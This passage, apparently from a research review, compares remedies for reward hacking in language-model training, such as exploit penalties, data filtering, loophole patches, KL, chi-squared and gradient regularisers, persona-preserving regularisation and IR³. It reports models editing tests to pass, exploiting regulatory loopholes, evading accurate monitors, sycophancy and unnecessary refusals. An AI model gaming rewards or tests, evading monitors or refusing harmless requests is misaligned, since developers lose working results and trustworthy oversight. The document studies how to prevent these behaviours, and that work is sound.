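The penalty had never applied to this kind of hack, so its effect went beyond the behaviour it was designed to stop. But even the model trained with the largest penalty still hacked five times as often on HumanEval as the model had before any of this training, when its rate was 0.03.

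Removing the hacked examples before the imitation stage worked better still. In the reinforcement learning that followed, hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems, the best result of any remedy. When a model almost never hacks at the start, reinforcement learning has little hacking to reinforce. Khalifa and colleagues report this result only for the Countdown task, so it's unclear whether filtering also beats a penalty on other programming problems.

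Filtering out bad examples cannot prevent all hacking, because two of the eight models tested learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, with no such examples to remove. An imperfect filter may only delay the problem. In a separate experiment, three smaller models imitated 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. Hacking rose most slowly at 5 per cent, but one model reached a hacking rate of about 80 per cent at all three percentages.

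Each of these remedies needs a way to recognise a hack. Filtering needs a reliable verdict on each training example only once, while a penalty needs a detector that runs throughout training. In Countdown-Code, comparing the files before and after is enough, because every hack involves changing the problem or the test. If p were 1, a hack would earn nothing and the penalised reward would equal the true reward. Developers usually need a penalty because they can't calculate the true reward, so they have to rely on a detector that misses some hacks.

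### Raising the cost of bad outcomes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied exploits that are much harder to recognise. It used 72 simulated settings, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed or proposed to close. A model reads the rules and a list of outcomes that gain or lose points, then writes a plan. A second language model works out the plan's outcomes and scores it. Nobody tells the first model to look for loopholes.

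When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system adds a written rule, or patch, that forbids it. Later plans that break a patch earn nothing. To measure what the model found, Liu, Mou and colleagues calculated

recall = known real-world fixes that match a loophole the model found / all known real-world fixes

With the ordinary scoring, recall in the settings based on real regulations was 61 per cent.

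They then multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by six factors from 0 to 20, without changing the points for good outcomes. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed roughly the same. Even at 20 times the usual penalty, the model found most of the known loopholes.

A simple calculation shows why larger penalties may do so little. If λ is the multiplier, a plan's expected score is

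points gained − λ · (chance of a bad outcome) · (points lost if it happens)

In a made-up example, an honest plan scores 5. One exploit gains 10 points but has a 20 per cent chance of an outcome that costs 10, so its expected score is 8. Another exploit gains 7 and never leads to a bad outcome. Raising λ from 1 to 20 cuts the first exploit's score to −30, but the second now scores highest, still at 7, and no value of λ would make the honest plan score higher. The experiment showed that larger penalties slowed the model down, but it didn't show that they redirected the model in this way.

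Patching one loophole seems to redirect the model's search to others. Liu, Mou and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the settings. The model found 12 to 65 different loopholes in each, and it kept finding new ones after its scores had peaked. Later plans often used the same underlying trick as earlier ones while complying with the wording of the patches, which tended to forbid a plan's visible features without addressing why it worked.

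The penalties may still have affected the model's behaviour despite these results. A loophole counts towards recall even if the model used it only once, so recall could stay the same while hacking became rarer. Khalifa and colleagues instead measured how often the model hacked. The patches also raise recall, because they stop the model from earning points with loopholes already found and leave it to look for others.

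### Where penalties hold

Penalties worked best where one check could cover many exploits. In Countdown-Code, a model can cheat in several ways, but all of them leave an edited file. Headline writers can invent many kinds of clickbait, but every misleading headline says or implies something the article doesn't support. The regulations offer no such check, because a plan can follow every rule and still defeat the rules' purpose. Recognising the exploit requires someone to know that purpose and express it in the reward. Domain experts could supply this knowledge, which larger penalties for outcomes already on the list can't add.

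An honest alternative also has to earn more reward than the remaining exploits. A correct Countdown solution earns the full reward, and a faithful headline can still attract clicks. If the best honest alternative scores less than a loophole that nobody has closed, training will still favour the loophole, however many others the developers have patched.

Wong and Engels (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models trained against highly accurate monitors can learn to evade them. They also found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking. This fits the arithmetic of GRPO in Countdown-Code, because easier problems produce more honest solutions, which raise the group's average reward above what a penalised hack can earn.

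## Does domain knowledge do better than regularisers that use none?

Rubrics, filters and penalties on known exploits all need someone to describe good or bad behaviour. Several other regularisers rely instead on general assumptions about exploits, such as that the reference policy rarely produces them or that small changes to the model would stop them working. Some of these regularisers have reduced reward hacking sharply. The papers that introduce them compare them mostly with the KL penalty and not with domain knowledge, so it is unclear which approach works better. In the three-headline example, the two approaches work best together.

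### Where the KL penalty gives no protection

The KL penalty is meant to ensure that a policy can make large gains in proxy reward only by incurring a large penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail to do so. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially in t if the error is light-tailed, but more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, extreme errors are rare, but a policy can still reach them despite the penalty.

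If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach any average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference policy, except that in a share c/t of cases it writes a response with an error above t. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about c. As t grows, these responses become rarer and the divergence shrinks towards zero. The true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the responses stay the same.

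The table shows what is required to raise the average proxy reward by about 10 in this way. The reference policy's chance of an error above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^−t in the light-tailed case.

| Error threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The exponential solution also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β. The normalising constant Z therefore doesn't exist, and the penalised objective has no best policy.

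The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think they are more likely to appear when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. They also prove that, with light tails, lowering beta raises the true reward without limit if the error is independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit. But they concede that this independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

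They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences that it scored unusually highly. The chat model was so unlikely to write the highest-scoring sequence that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain hacking of reward models like these.

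A reward with an upper limit can't be heavy-tailed, so limiting the reward prevents the failure that heavy tails cause. But models still learned to exploit rubric scores, which run from 0 to 1, so a limit doesn't prevent reward hacking in general.

### Making rare responses more expensive

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(p ‖ q) = the average of p(y)/q(y) over responses y that the trained model writes, minus 1

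KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a response that the trained model writes 1,000 times as often as the reference policy counts as 6.9 under KL and 1,000 under chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 in the first row and 100 million in the second, so making the exploit rarer and more extreme no longer reduces the penalty.

The method assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, under the reference policy. Let s_proxy and s_true be their standard deviations under that policy. Then

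true gain / s_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain / s_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

To see why, split the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised true reward and √(1 − ρ²) times a part uncorrelated with it. Training can raise either part, but a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) says that the average of the uncorrelated part can rise by at most √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. Maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising

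expected r(y) − λ · √χ², with λ = s_proxy · √(1 − ρ²)

If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved. The theorem doesn't promise that training can get it there.

In the three-headline example, the correlation ρ is 0.35 and λ is 0.55. The best policy writes B 77 per cent of the time and C, the "shocking" headline, 23 per cent. Its true reward is 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the KL penalty at its best setting. The bound guarantees at least 0.43. But if the developers believed the correlation was 0.9, they would set λ to 0.26, the model would write C 48 per cent of the time, and the true reward would be only 0.03. Estimating the correlation requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's responses, and those rewards may need expert judgement.

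The benefit was small when Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, using a larger reward model to supply the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and the policy trained without a regulariser scored 9.16. Policies trained with the KL and chi-squared penalties scored 16.81 and 16.94. The difference between those two scores is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Both scores are for the best strength of each penalty, which developers would have to guess if they couldn't measure the true reward.

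The gains were larger for systems that act over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalising changes to individual doses did not improve on the reference policy, because small changes could still add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in how often the system reached each combination of patient state and dose improved the true reward.

### Avoiding fragile solutions

Gradient regularisation doesn't use a reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues maximise

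expected r(y) − w · (size of the gradient)²

where w sets the strength. The gradient measures how much the expected reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they calculate the gradient, move the parameters a small step along it, and calculate it again.

The idea is that exploits are often fragile. A judge might give a wrong answer full marks only if it contains a particular arrangement of brackets, so slightly different responses would get very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, the proxy must be wrong about some of them. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for responses that vary continuously, but text is discrete. Their evidence for language models comes from experiments in which the gradient and the reward model's errors tended to fall together.

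They found the same pattern with reference resets, an existing technique that makes the current model the new reference policy after a fixed number of steps. If every stage reached its best policy, i stages would produce the same policy as one stage with a penalty of β/i. In practice, resets worked better than either a smaller β or a gradually falling one. In a summarisation task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, but made almost no difference to another model that already won 82.5 per cent of comparisons. Resets also need many more training steps.

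The first three results columns in the table give each method's win rate against reference answers to general instructions. The last two give its accuracy on school mathematics after training with a language-model judge. All results are percentages, and the headings give the number of parameters.

| Training | Instructions, 0.5 billion | Instructions, 1.5 billion | Instructions, 3 billion | Maths, 0.5 billion | Maths, 1.5 billion |
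|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regulariser | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The mathematics results are more convincing because the answers are either right or wrong. On the instruction tasks, GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the preferences behind the reward model and judged the final responses, so any response it wrongly preferred would count as an improvement. The researchers tuned the KL penalty for the instruction tasks but not for mathematics, so a poor setting may explain some of the gap there. Resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation with the most accurate of three reward models.

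Training took only slightly longer. In one set-up, each update to the model took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds either way.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could favour a robust exploit, though they didn't see this happen. Clickbait may be such an exploit. If "shocking" attracts clicks in almost any headline, small changes to the rest of the wording won't lose the reward, and gradient regularisation would do little to remove the word. Padding an answer to satisfy more of a rubric may be equally robust.

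### Preserving the default behaviour

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, apply the KL penalty where the model isn't being trained on the task. Developers often fine-tune with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Zhao and colleagues propose that the model's default persona, the way it behaves without such an instruction, also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Their persona-preserving regularisation (PPR) trains the model with a system prompt but penalises changes in what it writes without one:

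training loss with the system prompt + w · KL(p ‖ q) without the system prompt

They tested it on programming problems with a deliberately faulty grader. A 4-billion-parameter model could write its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error. The table gives percentages for average accuracy across four system prompts, calculated from the reported figures, and for the range of hacking rates.

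| Training | Average accuracy | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.5 | 0 |
| No regulariser | 44.0 | 41.8 to 54.7 |
| KL penalty | 40.3 | 0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 23.3 to 45.1 |
| PPR | 44.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

Without a regulariser, the model hacked 53.6 per cent of the time even when prompted not to. The ordinary KL penalty stopped the hacking but lost most of the accuracy gain, while PPR kept the gain.

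Inoculation prompting trains the model with a prompt that describes the exploit and permits it, so that the model associates hacking with that prompt. It was the only method in the table that used knowledge of the exploit, and it did worse than both KL-based methods. This is weak evidence about whether domain knowledge helps, though, because the prompt contained no advice about how to program well.

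Zhao and colleagues also varied the strength of PPR from 0.01 to 1. Hacking stayed at or below 0.7 per cent, except under a fifth prompt, which explained the loophole and encouraged the model to use it. Under that prompt, the rate was 7.6 per cent at the smallest strength and fell as the strength increased. Larger strengths mainly reduced accuracy.

The fall in hacking is too large to be chance, but the accuracy results are less certain. There were only three training runs per method and 150 test problems, so a four-point gap is a difference of six problems. The table gives results for the KL penalty at only one strength, and a weaker penalty might have kept more accuracy.

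PPR relies on the default behaviour being free of the exploit, as it was here. It also works less well when the training examples contain the exploit. In a separate experiment with supervised training on examples of reward hacking, PPR cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5 to 10.7 per cent, but hacking under the training prompt rose from 69.0 to 74.2 per cent. A headline writer trained directly on click data might therefore keep using "shocking" in the headlines it was trained to write, but stop using it elsewhere.

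### Finding the exploit after training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to work out which features a trained model has learned to exploit, then train it again without the incentive. Their method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, collect one response from the trained model and four from the model before training. Train a network to score responses so that the trained model's response comes first.
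2. Use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, to split each score into contributions from those features.
3. Compare the contributions on known examples of hacking with their usual levels. Flag features that raise the score and are more than two standard deviations above normal.
4. Fine-tune the model again on a reward that leaves out or penalises the flagged features.

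The first step, like DPO, relies on the link between a reward and the change in a model's probabilities. Across five reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. In a test where the model had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features, including wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

The method still needs some prior knowledge. Step 3 uses a set of labelled hacks, which Beigi and colleagues put at about 100 to 500 examples, so someone must be able to recognise the hacking, even if they can't explain it. The method also can't prevent the first, flawed round of training.

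One comparison tests a length penalty, which targets a known exploit, against a KL penalty, which is a general regulariser. The gap between proxy and true reward was 1.86 after ordinary training, 1.42 with the KL penalty, 1.32 with the length penalty and 0.41 with the best version of IR³. Unnecessary refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 per cent after ordinary training to 18.2 per cent with the KL penalty, 16.8 per cent with the length penalty and 8.2 per cent with IR³. The length penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty, and the results table includes no measure of random variation. A length penalty also uses very limited domain knowledge, since it doesn't indicate which parts of an answer are worth keeping.

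### What each method depends on

The table compares these methods with the two main ways of using domain knowledge.

| Method | What developers must know or assume | Extra cost | Unforeseen exploits | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | How strongly proxy and true reward correlate | Some true rewards to estimate the correlation | Discouraged if the reference policy rarely writes them | Slightly better than KL in one language-model test |
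| Gradient regularisation | Exploits are fragile | More computation per update | Discouraged if fragile | Higher accuracy than KL |
| PPR | The default behaviour is free of the exploit | Extra responses without the system prompt | Discouraged if absent from default behaviour | Accuracy gain kept in one test |
| IR³ | What hacking looks like | Labelled hacks and a second round of training | Likely to be missed if unlike the examples | General abilities within 3 per cent |
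| Knowledge in the prompt | True claims about the task | Finding and testing the claims | Discouraged if a claim applies | Better headlines in one study |
| Knowledge in the reward | True claims and a way to check responses | Writing criteria and running a judge | Penalised if a criterion applies | Gains in some tests, worse answers with incomplete rubrics |

Regularisers that use no domain knowledge are attractive when nobody can predict the exploit. PPR contains no rule against overwriting tests, yet it prevented a model from doing so. These methods also don't require anyone to collect and check claims about the domain, and a mistaken claim can't misdirect the training.

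However, like the KL penalty, these regularisers can't distinguish a rare exploit from a rare good idea, and they offer little protection against an exploit that is already common, robust and part of the model's default behaviour. A sound claim about what readers resent could help in both cases if the model or a judge applies it correctly.

Developers can combine domain knowledge with a regulariser that uses none. In the three-headline example, giving the reference policy the sound knowledge block raises the correlation between clicks and true reward from 0.35 to 0.81, because most of the remaining variation is between the plain headline and the specific one. With the chi-squared penalty set accordingly, the model writes B 96 per cent of the time and the true reward reaches 0.92, compared with 0.54 for the chi-squared penalty alone and at most 0.81 for the knowledge block with a KL penalty.

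The correlation can also reveal bad knowledge. The mistaken claim about strong emotion changes the correlation from 0.35 to −0.31, but a check of average quality before training would miss the mistake. Developers with true rewards for a modest sample of headlines could see from the change in correlation that training on clicks would do harm, and revise the claim before training.

### The missing experiment

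The papers on the chi-squared penalty, gradient regularisation, PPR and IR³ don't compare their methods with one based on domain knowledge, and the abstract of the headline study doesn't list any of these four methods among its alternatives. The study's standard model used DPO, which already pulls the model towards the reference policy. The study therefore shows that domain knowledge can improve on ordinary regularisation, but not that it beats the newer kinds.

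A useful experiment would train copies of one model on the same flawed reward, each with a different method. The methods would be a well-tuned KL penalty, each of the newer regularisers, domain knowledge alone, and domain knowledge combined with the best of the other regularisers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a medical conversation task that could be used, which partly rewards the model for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Doctors could write the domain knowledge, and other doctors could judge the answers without knowing which method produced them.

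The budget should include the doctors' time as well as computing. The hours they spend writing criteria could instead be used to measure the true reward on a sample, which would help tune the chi-squared penalty, or to label hacks for IR³. The test should also include an exploit that the doctors haven't been told about, to show how far their knowledge extends beyond the failures they had in mind. It should include another that the reference policy already uses often, because that is where the regularisers' assumptions are weakest.
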